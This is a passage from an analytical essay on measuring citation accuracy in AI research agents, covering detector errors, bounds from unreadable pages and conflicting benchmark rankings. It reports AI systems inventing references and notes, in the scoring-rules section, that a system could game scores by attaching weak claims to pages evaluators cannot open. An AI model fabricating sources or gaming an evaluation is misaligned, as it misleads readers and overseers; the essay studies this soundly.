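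This correction is rough because the two studies used different rules and their links differed in age. A lookup can also miss a stored copy if the address carries a tracking tag. Even so, Google's agent probably invented links in 2025, while OpenAI's agent may have invented few or none.

### A 17 percent rate that fell to 0.14 percent

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes a case in which an evaluator mistook a detector's failures for fabrication. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work, and blamed AI for much of this. After a reader asked how the figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of errors, İlter re-examined the data and withdrew the claim. A new audit, published in November, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent.

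The audit covered reference lists in academic papers, not links from research agents, but the steps were similar. A program extracted identifiers from text, looked them up and treated failed lookups as evidence of fabrication. The first audit worked from PDF files, where the extraction software often lost the space between an identifier and the words after it, so the program looked up a combined string that wasn't a real identifier. This explained 116 of the 154 citations labelled as broken links. Another 33 had identifiers that the software had cut short.

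For the second audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files and traced all 939 supposed phantoms. An automated search confirmed 652 as real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the source files and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the 939 was a fabricated reference. The first audit had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 actual fabrications.

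The new audit records "not found" and "not checked" separately, and a failed lookup never counts as evidence that a work doesn't exist. İlter prepared the verdicts with an AI assistant and no second person checked them independently, so a few may be wrong. Four references remained unresolved, but counting all of them as fabricated would raise the fabrication rate only to 0.19 percent.

Rao and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. It extracts addresses by pattern, so a stray bracket or a missing character could turn a good link into one that fails and has no archived copy. How often this happened is unknown, but two results suggest that it may have. The researchers excluded three systems whose links had all counted as invented, and suggested that these systems hadn't searched the web. One was Nvidia's AI-Q research assistant, which is built to search the web, so a fault in the link check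 seems at least as likely. Four OpenAI models also had no stale links at all, which is odd enough to justify checking the extracted addresses by hand.

### Working links to works that don't exist

An invented source can also come with a working link. Nine of the 13 fabrications İlter found were "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cited Self-Refine, a well-known paper on language models, with the correct preprint identifier but an invented list of authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. The identifier leads to a real paper, so the reference would pass a link check. An automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

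Finding such cases requires comparing the whole reference with the source, as Romanov and colleagues did by hand. Two of the agents invented references. Qwen3.7-Plus made up 27 of the 60 different papers it cited and got details such as the authors, year or journal wrong for another 31, which left two correct references. GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69.

Google's research agent, tested in the Gemini 3.1 Pro era, was one of the five that invented no references. This is consistent with its 13.3 percent rate in the earlier study, because the agent had changed, the later task covered one narrow scientific subject, and a reference to a real paper can still have a bad link.

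### Checking one link and checking the detector

An evaluator can check a doubtful link by comparing the extracted address with the original report, then opening it in an ordinary browser, with and without "www" and any tracking tags. If it still fails, a search for the title may show that the page has moved. The log from an API run can be more decisive, because if the search tool returned the address, the model didn't invent it. If none of these checks settles whether the link is real, it belongs in the unknown class.

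Nobody can do this by hand for 100,000 links, but an evaluator can measure how often the automated check goes wrong. One sample would contain links that people have confirmed as real, including pages that have since disappeared. The other would contain addresses that the evaluator has made up on the same kinds of sites. If the check flags a share *f* of the real links and a share *d* of the made-up ones, and *p* is the share it flags in a set of reports, then:

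True invented rate = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose the check wrongly flags 2 percent of real links and catches 70 percent of invented ones. If it flags 3 percent of a system's links, invented links make up about 1.5 percent of the total. If it flags 13 percent, they make up about 16 percent. The same check can therefore overstate the problem for a system that rarely invents links and understate it for one that often does.

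## How far can unreachable pages move a score?

An evaluator who can't open a cited page doesn't know whether it supports the claim, so the verdict is missing data in the statistical sense. How the evaluator counts these pages can change a system's score by tens of percentage points or reverse the ranking of two systems.

### The score under each rule

Suppose a set of reports contains *N* claim-source pairs. The evaluator manages to judge *J* of them and finds support in *S*. Two ratios describe the result:

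Coverage: *c* = *J* / *N*

Accuracy among judged pairs: *p* = *S* / *J*

If the evaluator counts every unread page as a failure, the score is *S* / *N*, which equals *cp*. If the evaluator excludes unread pages, the score is *p*. The true score, meaning the one the same judge would give after reading every page, also depends on *q*, the share of unread pairs in which the page supports the claim:

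True score = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*

Nobody has measured *q*, but it must be between 0 and 1, so the true score lies between *cp* and *cp* + (1 − *c*). The width of this range is 1 − *c*, the share of pairs that the evaluator couldn't judge. An evaluator who can judge 70 percent of the pairs has a 30-point range, and collecting more reports won't shrink it if coverage stays the same.

Excluding unread pages amounts to assuming that *q* equals *p*. The resulting error is:

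*p* − true score = (1 − *c*)(*p* − *q*)

Excluding unreachable pages leaves the score unbiased only if those pages support their claims as often as the pages that opened. A timeout on a busy server may have nothing to do with whether the page supports the claim. An invented address can't support any claim, because the page never existed. Excluding a paywalled journal article could bias the score in either direction, since the article may fully support the claim, or the agent may have read only the abstract and guessed the rest.

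Counting unread pages as failures gives the true score only if none of them supports the claim it is cited for. That assumption is reasonable for invented links but too strict for a government report that the fetcher couldn't read because it was a PDF.

### Two systems in two different orders

In this invented example, two systems each produce 100 citations:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
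| Pages the evaluator could read | 90 | 60 |
| Citations with support | 72 | 54 |
| Score if unread pages are excluded | 80% | 90% |
| Score if unread pages count as failures | 72% | 54% |
| Range for the true score | 72–82% | 54–94% |

System B leads by 10 points under the first rule and trails by 18 under the second. The ranges overlap, so these results can't show which system is better. B is certain to lead only if more than 28 of its 40 unread pages support their claims, and certain to trail only if fewer than 18 do. From 18 to 28, the order also depends on how many of A's ten unread pages support their claims.

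Either rule could also reward poor citation choices. If evaluators exclude unread pages, a system can protect its score by attaching its weakest claims to pages that fetchers can't open. If they count unread pages as failures, a system can raise its score by avoiding journals and official sites that block crawlers, even when those are the best sources.

### The range for CiteTrace

Seo and colleagues judged 761,495 of the 1,271,046 pairs in CiteTrace, so coverage was 59.9 percent. Most of the other pairs cited pages that the crawler couldn't read. Filters removed another 41,450 pairs, mainly because the text to be scored was code or part of a table.

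The fidelity failure rate among judged pairs was 30.6 percent, with about 233,000 failures. The true rate across all pairs could be anywhere from 18 percent, if no unjudged pair failed, to 58 percent, if they all did. Excluding the filtered pairs narrows the range only slightly, to between 19 and 57 percent.

The same calculation for each model shows how little the ranking settles:

| Model | Coverage | Failure rate among judged pairs | Range for the true failure rate |
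|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.0% | 12.3% | 9.5–32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% | 13.1% | 10.6–29.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 78.0% | 18.0% | 14.0–36.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.2% | 30.0% | 12.4–71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 33.1% | 13.6–72.4% |
| Sonar | 68.9% | 34.1% | 23.5–54.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 49.2% | 40.5% | 19.9–70.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.3% | 42.3% | 29.3–60.0% |
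| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 53.4% | 42.6% | 22.8–69.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6% | 44.9% | 32.1–60.5% |

Of the 45 possible pairwise comparisons among the ten models, only one has a certain result: Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower failure rate than GPT-5 mini. Even that result assumes that CiteTrace scored Claude's own sentences rather than passages quoted from the cited pages.

The ends of these ranges are unlikely, since they require all of a model's unread pages to pass or all of them to fail. But a much smaller difference could change the order of models with similar scores. Gemini 3 Flash is four points better than Sonar among judged pairs. If Sonar's unread pages failed as often as its judged ones, Gemini would fall behind once more than 37 percent of its own unread pages failed. Its failure rate on the pages CiteTrace judged was 30 percent.

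### Are the published failure rates too low?

Seo and colleagues describe all their failure rates as "conservative lower bounds", which is true only if unread pages fail more often than judged ones.

They make a reasonable case for source suitability, which measures whether a type of source is credible for the subject. The crawler lost many forum and blog pages, and such sources automatically fail under their scoring rules in medicine, law and finance. They estimate that including the lost pages would add 7 to 9 percentage points to the suitability failure rate in these high-stakes subjects. They compare this estimate with the 27.1 percent rate for all subjects, but the rate for the high-stakes subjects was 38.3 percent, so the corrected rate would be about 45 to 47 percent.

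They also observed that the PDFs the crawler couldn't read came mainly from official and research sources, which score well on suitability. Losing them makes the measured failure rate too high, which counts against treating it as a lower bound. An evaluator could judge the suitability of many of these sources without opening the pages, because an address often shows whether it belongs to a ministry, a journal or a forum.

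Fidelity is harder to judge, since an address doesn't show whether the page supports a claim. The only argument Seo and colleagues give for fidelity concerns links that were never reachable. These made up 14 to 16 percent of the links from Google's two models and 2 to 5 percent of those from the others. Counting them as failures would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's fidelity failure rate from 33 to 51 percent.

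The ten models produced 75,926 never-reachable links. If all of them were failures, the published rate of 30.6 percent would be a lower bound as long as at least 18 percent of the other unjudged pairs also failed. That seems likely, given how often the judged pairs failed. But about 60 percent of the never-reachable links came from Google's models, and some of those may have been broken redirects to real pages. If only the other companies' never-reachable links are counted as certain failures, the required rate rises to 26 percent. The published rate may well be too low, but the paper doesn't establish this.

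The argument about forums and blogs doesn't apply to fidelity. Seo and colleagues report that suitability and fidelity failures are statistically independent, so losing unsuitable sources need not affect the fidelity rate. The comparison across models even points the opposite way. GPT-5 took 42 percent of its citations from official sources and had a fidelity failure rate of 42 percent, while the two Claude models took about a third of theirs from blogs and failed far less often. Differences between vendors could explain this, but the comparison gives no reason to expect the missing blog citations to be less faithful.

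### A study that left the direction open

Naboulsi (2026) was more cautious about a similar problem in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which tested whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it invent more references. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to 12 open models, and registered the analysis plan before querying any of them. The study checked whether the cited works existed, not whether they supported the claims.

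A program first looked up each work in scholarly and legal databases. An LLM judge then searched the web for the works the program hadn't confirmed. Some publishers' sites refused the judge access, and how often this happened depended on the subject. When Naboulsi had the judge recheck 6,852 citations that the databases had confirmed, it couldn't resolve 3.6 percent of the medical ones and 2.1 percent of the scientific ones. It noted refused access for 27 of the 101 unresolved medical citations and 12 of the 75 scientific ones. These counts are minimums, because the judge may not have noted every refusal. Only 12 legal citations were unresolved, too few for a useful rate.

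The main analysis excluded an answer if the judge could resolve none of the works cited in it. Among answers with citations, this removed 0.03 percent in science, 0.10 percent in medicine and 3.90 percent in law. For questions about little-cited court cases, it removed 6.4 percent. The legal rates were higher largely because the judge couldn't use the main case-law database.

An unresolved work may be a real article behind a paywall, or it may not exist. Excluding real works makes the models look worse than they are, and excluding invented ones makes them look better. Naboulsi therefore writes, "We cannot sign the resulting bias," meaning that its direction is unknown.

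A smaller test within the study shows that both *q* and its relation to *p* can change from one batch to another. Naboulsi had the judge reconsider 500 citations, half from early in the original run and half from a later period when it had searched less thoroughly. On the second attempt, the judge classed 29 of the 46 unresolved citations in the early half as fabricated (63 percent), compared with 40 percent of the other 204. In the later half, it classed 14 of the 33 unresolved citations as real and 14 as fabricated, and left 5 unresolved, which was close to the mix in the rest of that half. Excluding unresolved citations would therefore have understated fabrication in the early half and made little difference in the later one. These results are only a rough guide, because the numbers are small and the judge tended to call real works fabricated.

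Naboulsi also repeated the main analysis with every unresolved work counted as fabricated, and the conclusions didn't change. That is convincing because the original analysis had excluded only 355 of 43,200 answers. The unread pages could have moved the overall rate by less than one point, compared with 40 points in CiteTrace.

The preregistered plan required this second analysis to have equal status only if the exclusion rate for little-cited works rose or fell steadily across the stages of training. The average rate over all subjects did neither, but the rate in law fell at every stage, from 7.8 to about 5.5 percent. Naboulsi gave the second analysis equal status anyway, because the average had hidden the pattern in law, the one subject with enough missing answers to matter.

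### The rules in use

Published tests differ widely in how they treat unreadable sources. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines opposite rules in a single score. The test gives AI systems 72 legal research tasks in Chinese and rates each cited law or case from 0 to 1 on whether it exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it applies to the claim. The citation's score is the product of the three ratings.

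If the evaluators' databases don't contain the law or case, the first rating is 0 and so is the citation's score. If the databases do contain it but the judge has too little text to assess the description or its application, the missing rating counts as 1. Missing evidence can therefore reduce a citation's score to 0 or not lower it at all, depending on which rating it affects. The test also gives a report with no citations a score of 1, whereas FACT, the citation test in DeepResearch Bench, gives it 0.

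Li and colleagues acknowledge that their databases may lack some valid authorities, but they accept this because readers should be able to check the sources independently. When a legal expert reviewed a sample, the automated check of whether each authority existed disagreed with the expert on 14 of 107 cases but only 3 of 257 laws, so the problem seems to be mainly with cases.

Such a rule can also change what a system writes. In one experiment, the researchers told a language model which citations in a set of reports had failed the existence check and had it revise the reports. The average citation score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Removing invented authorities improves the reports, but the same process could remove a genuine case that the databases didn't contain.

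*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) depends less on cited pages because its checking agent searches the web for evidence about each factual statement. The agent labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The score is the number of right statements divided by the total, so an unknown statement lowers it as much as a wrong one. Manus scored highest of the nine systems tested, at 82.3 percent. A reader with the counts for each label can find a score's upper limit by counting the unknown statements as right.

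*ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested links to papers in AI-written reviews of research ideas, and counted a link as invalid only if the website's status code clearly showed that it was. The researchers present their invalid rates as lower bounds, and the true rates may be much higher. The rate for Llama-3.3-70B was 19 percent, but a manual check of some outputs found that in certain reviews up to 80 percent of its citations were invented.

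The main text of the DeepResearch Bench paper doesn't state how FACT treats unread pages. If FACT marks a citation as "not support" when the page fails to download, differences in the share of cited pages that opened could explain much of the gap between agents. OpenAI's agent had a citation accuracy of 78 percent, compared with 90 percent for Perplexity's. The two could have been equally accurate on the pages that opened if that share was about 14 percent lower for OpenAI's agent. This is plausible because about 10 percent of its links failed when Rao and colleagues tested them later, and their count left out pages that blocked bots. Du and colleagues instead attribute the gap to Perplexity's better recall of the text it retrieved.

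The table includes two tests described earlier, DeepTRACE and LiveResearchBench. The last column gives the value of *q* that each rule implies.

| Test | Treatment of a source that the evaluator couldn't read | Implied *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues, CiteTrace | Excludes the pair | Equal to *p* |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, DeepTRACE | Excludes the page | Equal to *p* |
| Naboulsi, main analysis | Excludes an answer if all its cited works are unresolved | Equal to *p* |
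| Naboulsi, second analysis | Counts unresolved works as fabricated | 0 |
| LiveResearchBench | Counts an invalid link as one error | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues, DeepResearchEval | Keeps "unknown" statements in the total | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, LegalCiteTrust, authority not found | Gives the citation a score of 0 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, LegalCiteTrust, too little text to judge | Gives full marks for the missing rating | 1 |
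| Moussa and colleagues, ScholarEval | Counts an unclear link as valid | 1 |
| Du and colleagues, FACT | Not stated in the main text | Unclear |

### Narrowing the range

Readers can calculate the range themselves if an evaluator publishes the number of pairs, the number judged and the number supported, but narrowing it takes more work.

A second fetcher can recover some of the pages the first one missed, because different programs fail on different pages. PDF and Office files accounted for 119,592 of the unread pairs in CiteTrace. A tool that could read them all would raise coverage from 60 to about 69 percent and cut the range from 40 points to 31. A second method also helped in Naboulsi's study, where database lookups alone would have excluded between 64 and 91 percent of legal answers, depending on the group. Adding the judge's web searches reduced this to between 2 and 5 percent.

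Seo and colleagues suggest using the Internet Archive for pages that block bots. The evaluator should choose the copy closest in date to the report, since the page may have changed. Archives don't have every page, and may be more likely to hold well-known pages than obscure ones. Finding more pages this way narrows the range of possible scores, but doesn't make it safe to exclude the pages that are still missing.

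If a fetcher reads most news pages but few forum pages, the overall score gives too much weight to news. An evaluator can calculate accuracy separately for each type of site, then weight the results by how often the system cited that type. Suppose half of system B's 100 citations are to forums. The fetcher reads all 50 of the other pages, and 47 of them support the claims they are cited for. It reads only 10 of the forum pages, and 7 of those support their claims. Accuracy is therefore 70 percent for forums and 94 percent for the other pages. Each group makes up half the citations, so the weighted score is 82 percent, compared with 90 percent when the evaluator excludes unread pages.

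This is unbiased if, within each type of site, the unread pages are like the ones that opened. This assumption is weaker than the previous one but can still be wrong. For example, the ten forums that opened may be small sites without bot protection, while most of the other 40 citations may be to Reddit. Ten pages are also a small sample to determine half of the score.

**A random sample of failures.** The most direct solution is to estimate *q*. The evaluator draws a random sample of unread pairs, and a person opens each page in an ordinary browser, with subscriptions where possible. The person should save the text and give it to the same judge that assessed the other pages, so that a difference between human and automated verdicts doesn't affect the result. If the sample contains *m* pairs and a share *q* of them are supported, the estimate is *cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*, with a 95 percent margin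 of error from the sample of about:

1.96 × (1 − *c*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *m*)

For CiteTrace, a sample of 400 pairs would give a margin of at most 2 points either way, instead of a range 40 points wide. Comparing the ten models would require a separate sample for each. The evaluator should sample pairs rather than addresses, because a popular page may account for many citations.

Some pages won't open for a person either. If a tenth of the sample is still unreadable, about 4 points of the original range remain, in addition to the margin of error. Systems A and B don't require sampling, since a person could try all 50 unread pages in an afternoon.

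## What can a score observed on a live product show?

Even an evaluator who can open every cited page has little control over a live product. The evaluator writes the prompt, chooses between the app and the API, and may be able to adjust a few settings. The vendor's system determines the searches, the pages read, the number of citations and the model used. Because the evaluator records what the system did without controlling these choices, reference accuracy on a live product is an observational metric.

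Two products given the same question write different claims and cite different pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared the citations that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity gave for 15 prompts on 6 June 2026. In 85 percent of comparisons between two products on the same prompt, the products had no cited address in common. ChatGPT cited about 18 addresses per prompt and Copilot fewer than five. The prompts all concerned software for tracking visibility in AI search, which Tannenbaum's company sells. But if citations overlap as little on other subjects, a test of reference accuracy judges each product on almost entirely different material, and one product may score higher because it made easier claims.

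The product's searches can also change without the evaluator knowing. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, a paper on counting which sources AI systems cite, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) note that Google describes its AI search as "issuing multiple related searches across subtopics and data sources". If Google changes how it splits a question into searches, the citations for the same question may change. An evaluator who can't see the searches can't tell whether they changed or the system started choosing differently among the results.

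### Description, ranking and explanation

People use a single score to support quite different statements, and some of these need much more evidence than others.

| Reading | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The judge accepted 90 percent of the citations in Perplexity's reports on these tasks in 2025 | The tasks, dates, product version and scoring rules |
| Ranking | Perplexity's reports had better citation support than those from Google's agent | The same tasks, period and scoring rules for both, similar shares of readable pages, and repeated runs |
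| Explanation | Perplexity scored higher because its model made better use of the text it retrieved | An experiment that changes one part of the system, or records of what each part did |

A score observed on a live product can correctly describe how accurate its references were, even if nobody knows why it scored that way. Scores can also rank products, but the ranking holds only for the versions and tasks tested. Explaining a score requires evidence from inside the system or control over part of it.

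In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran open research agents that kept a full trace of each run. Their method first uses the logs to find technical faults, such as a malformed search, a dead link or a website that blocked the agent. A language model then examines the trace for research mistakes, such as ignoring a conflict between sources or adding claims that the retrieved pages don't support. Separating technical faults from research mistakes stops an evaluator from blaming the model's reasoning for a page that failed to load.

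### Three products, two tests and opposite rankings

Du and colleagues published DeepResearch Bench in June 2025. In December, *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* introduced FINDER, which uses longer versions of DeepResearch Bench's 100 tasks. Both papers report citation accuracy from the FACT procedure. All three product families in both tests scored lower in FINDER, and their ranking reversed.

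| Test | Perplexity | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, June 2025 | Deep Research: 90.24% | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research: 81.44% | Deep Research: 77.96% |
| FINDER, December 2025 | Deep Research: 5.25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research: 57.09% | o3 Deep Research: 65.98% |
| CiteTrace, March–April 2026 | Sonar: 66%; Sonar Reasoning Pro: 82% | Gemini 3 Flash: 70%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 67% | GPT-5: 58%; GPT-5 mini: 55% |
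| *Cited but Not Verified*, May 2026 | Not tested | Gemini 3 Flash: 45%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 49% | GPT-5.2: 59%; GPT-5.4: 48% |

The dates for DeepResearch Bench, FINDER and *Cited but Not Verified* are publication dates, while the CiteTrace dates show when the researchers collected the answers. The CiteTrace figures are the share of judged citations that did not count as fidelity failures.

The deep research products in the first two rows are no longer current. The 2026 scores are newer, but they don't cover vendors' deep research products. CiteTrace tested search-equipped models through APIs, and Onweller and colleagues ran the models in their own agent. Newer models have since replaced even those. By July 2026, the ChatGPT answers that Mehri and colleagues collected came from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's developer guide now uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples.

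Differences down a column don't show progress or decline, because the tasks, systems and scoring rules all change between rows. Scores also varied widely between systems in two other tests from 2025, from roughly 40 to 80 percent for citation accuracy in DeepTRACE and from 31 to 79 percent for match rates in ReportBench. Each test used its own rules, so neither shows which of the FACT rankings is right.

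The order of two models from the same company can also reverse between tests. In DeepResearch Bench, Perplexity's Sonar had a citation accuracy of 74 percent and Sonar Reasoning Pro had 39 percent. In CiteTrace, about a year later, Sonar Reasoning Pro was 16 points ahead. A buyer who relied on the earlier score might have picked the wrong model. However, the two tests differ too much to show that either model changed.

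### Why did Perplexity's score fall from 90 to 5 percent?

The FINDER team suggests that the lower scores "likely" come from its harder prompts. Seven experts rewrote the DeepResearch Bench tasks to add requirements for length, scope and format. These requirements could well have made the claims harder to support, but several other things may have changed too.

| Possible cause | Evidence from the two papers | Can they exclude it? |
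|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | The experts made the tasks longer and more specific | No |
| A different product version | The tests took place at different times in 2025 | No |
| The app or the API | FINDER describes its commercial agents as accessible through APIs; the earlier OpenAI reports probably came from ChatGPT | No |
| Unreadable pages or faulty extraction | These problems left three other systems in FINDER without a usable score | No |
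| A different scoring formula | Both papers name FACT | Only if FINDER applied it unchanged |
| Chance variation between runs | Each score covers 100 tasks | Very unlikely to explain an 85-point fall |
| Much worse reports | Perplexity's overall quality score barely changed, from 42.25 to 41.62 | Makes it less likely |

The entry about the app follows from the dates. The DeepResearch Bench preprint came out earlier in June 2025 than 26 June, the date on OpenAI's deep research models for the API. The quality score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The DeepResearch Bench evaluators remove citations before grading quality, so a report could have kept its score while its citations got worse.

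Perplexity's 5.25 percent also fits badly with another figure in the same table. FINDER gives Perplexity an average of 29.31 supported citations per report, almost the same as the 31.26 in DeepResearch Bench. Under the FACT formulas, the number of supported citations in a report equals its accuracy multiplied by its number of unique claim-source pairs. The average number supported therefore can't exceed the average accuracy multiplied by the number of pairs in the largest report:

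29.31 ≤ 0.0525 × pairs in the largest report

At least one report must therefore have contained 558 or more unique pairs. In DeepResearch Bench, Perplexity's reports averaged about 35. One report that large is possible, but an error in the data or a change in the formula seems more likely. The figures for AFM, an open model in the same test, would likewise require a report with at least 351 pairs. Until someone checks the underlying records, the 5.25 percent isn't reliable even as a description of Perplexity's reports.

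The drops in Google's and OpenAI's scores don't have this problem, but their causes are just as uncertain. Supported citations per report fell from 111 to 48 for Google's agent and rose from 41 to 77 for OpenAI's. Harder prompts alone might have caused both changes if the two agents responded differently to the new instructions. A change of product or interface could also have caused them.

An evaluator could test the effect of the prompts by sending both versions of each task to the same product on the same day, in random order. The 2025 products are no longer available for this test, but researchers could still score the old and new reports with the same extraction program, fetcher and judge. If the gap shrank, part of it came from differences in scoring. This comparison would be imperfect because some of the cited pages will have changed or disappeared.

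### Does a high score show better recall of sources?

Du and colleagues took Perplexity's lead in DeepResearch Bench as a sign that it was better able to "accurately recall relevant content from the retrieved text". They may be right, but the score doesn't show this, because they didn't see what text any of the agents had retrieved.

An agent could get the same high score by making simpler claims, copying sentences closely or citing pages that the evaluator's fetcher can open. It could also search well enough to find pages that state the answer plainly, which are easy for the model to use. Perplexity's agent gave far fewer supported citations per report than Google's, so their reports were not comparable, and a report with fewer claims may leave out the ones that are hardest to support.

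Other results in the same table are evidence against a general strength at Perplexity. Its four search models scored between 39 and 79 percent, so the company had some of the lowest scores in the test as well as one of the highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary search scored 94 percent, higher than any deep research agent, and gave about ten supported citations per task. Applying the same reasoning to FINDER would imply that Perplexity's agent had lost nearly all of its ability to recall sources within months, which is implausible.

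To test recall directly, researchers would have to give each model the same retrieved pages and the same points to cover, then compare how accurately the models reported them. Seo and colleagues propose a version of this test for CiteTrace that changes only the model, then only the retrieved text. They write that the closed search systems of commercial products currently prevent this test.

### How much of citation quality comes from the provider?

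CiteTrace is a better basis for ranking models than a comparison across papers, because its ten models answered the same questions in the same period. Seo and colleagues report that the provider accounts for 88 to 96 percent of the variance in citation quality, and they attribute this to "the provider's search infrastructure rather than to model capability".

The failure rates show the pattern behind the claim. Fidelity is whether the page supports the statement it is cited for, and suitability is whether that type of source is credible for the subject.

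| Provider | Fidelity failure rates of its two models | Gap | Suitability failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3% and 13.1% | 0.8 points | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 18.0% and 34.1% | 16.1 points | 30.5% |
| Google | 30.0% and 33.1% | 3.1 points | 31.4% |
| xAI | 40.5% and 42.6% | 2.1 points | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 42.3% and 44.9% | 2.6 points | 11.7% |

Two models from the same provider had similar fidelity failure rates, except at Perplexity, while rates differed widely between providers. To measure this clustering, the researchers calculated how far each model's average fidelity score lay from the overall average, then divided that variation into a part between providers (152,431) and a part between models from the same provider (20,222). The 88 percent for fidelity is the provider part's share of the sum.

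That sum leaves out the variation among each model's citations, which is far larger. The fidelity scores have a standard deviation of 1.73 on a five-point scale, so the total variation across 761,495 citations is about 2.28 million. Providers account for about 7 percent of that variation, compared with about 4 percent for the suitability of sources and 0.3 percent for how well a source's purpose matches the question. The provider therefore explains most of the difference between the models' averages, but very little of the difference in quality between individual citations.

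Ten models in five pairs are also a small sample. Even random pairs of these models would account for 44 percent of the variation between models on average. The actual pairs account for 90 percent when each model's fidelity failure rate is given equal weight, which is probably too high to be chance. But that figure depends heavily on Anthropic, whose low failure rates may reflect text that the API quoted from the cited page. Without Anthropic's two models, the figure falls to 75 percent, against 43 percent for random pairs. With only eight models, a gap of that size could be chance.

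The larger problem is that models from one provider may share not only a search service but also training methods, instructions, rules for when to cite and the format in which the API returns citations. CiteTrace's scoring followed that format, so the evaluators' procedure also differed between providers. Comparing providers can't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of the search index. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their data don't support a causal division between retrieval and generation, but their main text makes stronger claims.

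Onweller and colleagues ran 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same research agent. Scores varied a great deal within a single company, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 77 percent on factual support and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 52 percent. The provider accounts for 42 percent of the variation between the 11 models, compared with 20 percent for random groups of the same sizes. These results are consistent with shared product design contributing to the clustering in CiteTrace, but the two tests also used different questions, models and scoring rules.

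Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had a much lower fidelity failure rate than Sonar, and Seo and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model use its sources. But xAI's reasoning model did slightly worse than the version without reasoning, and two pairs with opposite results can't establish a general effect. Sonar Reasoning Pro also gave about half as many citations as Sonar, and judging by their names, the two models seem to differ in more than reasoning, so something else may explain the lower failure rate.

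### An experiment on search depth

Observational results conflict on whether more citations mean worse ones. In CiteTrace, the fidelity failure rate was 33.7 percent for responses with one to five citations and 28.2 percent for those with more than 20. Onweller and colleagues found the opposite pattern across companies, where OpenAI's models produced the most citations and had lower factual support than Anthropic's. Either pattern could arise because the models that cite more also differ in other ways.

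Onweller and colleagues then ran an experiment with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in which they varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) the agent could make. Because they set the limit themselves, they could compare each model with itself at different limits.

| Maximum tool calls | Facts supported, GPT-5.4 | Facts supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
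| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. The average fall was 42 percentage points, which the paper gives as "approximately 42%". GPT-5.4 lost 79 percent of its starting score and Claude lost 28 percent. At every setting, more than 92 percent of links still worked and more than 92 percent of pages were relevant.

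This is good evidence that raising the limit lowered the support score in this agent, at least for these two models. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the paper doesn't give the number of citations at each setting. A report based on two tool calls probably contains few citations. GPT-5.4's 78.6 percent could be 11 out of 14, which would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 52 to 92 percent. Its score also fell unevenly, dropping 33 points between limits of 2 and 10, changing little between 30 and 100, and dropping another 20 points at 150.

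This agent's scores can differ noticeably even with the same model. In the paper's main test, where the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 percent. In the depth experiment, it scored 35.5 percent with a limit of 70 and 37.2 percent with a limit of 100. These gaps of more than ten points suggest that the choice of questions or other details of the set-up affect the score considerably.

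Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which the model has more material to combine and mixes up which claim came from which source. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the reports as well as the amount of material. An agent that has made 150 tool calls can write more claims, and more detailed ones, than an agent that has made two. Detailed claims are harder to support even if the model handles its sources equally well. To isolate overload, researchers could ask for the same claims each time and add irrelevant pages to what the model reads. A lower share of supported claims also doesn't mean there are fewer of them, since a longer report may contain more supported and more unsupported claims.

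The result doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT or Gemini. Their agents decide when to stop searching, and may divide the work so that no single model handles all the material. The result therefore doesn't show that Google's agent scored below Perplexity's in 2025 because it searched more. But developers can run similar experiments on commercial models. For example, they could run the same set of questions while randomly varying OpenAI's setting for the amount of search-result text. This would show the effect of that setting on the live model, although the rest of the system would remain hidden.

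### How much do the citations change between runs?

A product can cite different pages when it receives the same question twice. Tannenbaum compared the addresses that three products cited on 5 and 6 June 2026 and measured turnover, the share of all cited addresses that appeared on only one of the two days. Average turnover was 67 percent, with 83 percent for ChatGPT, 77 percent for Copilot and 46 percent for Perplexity.

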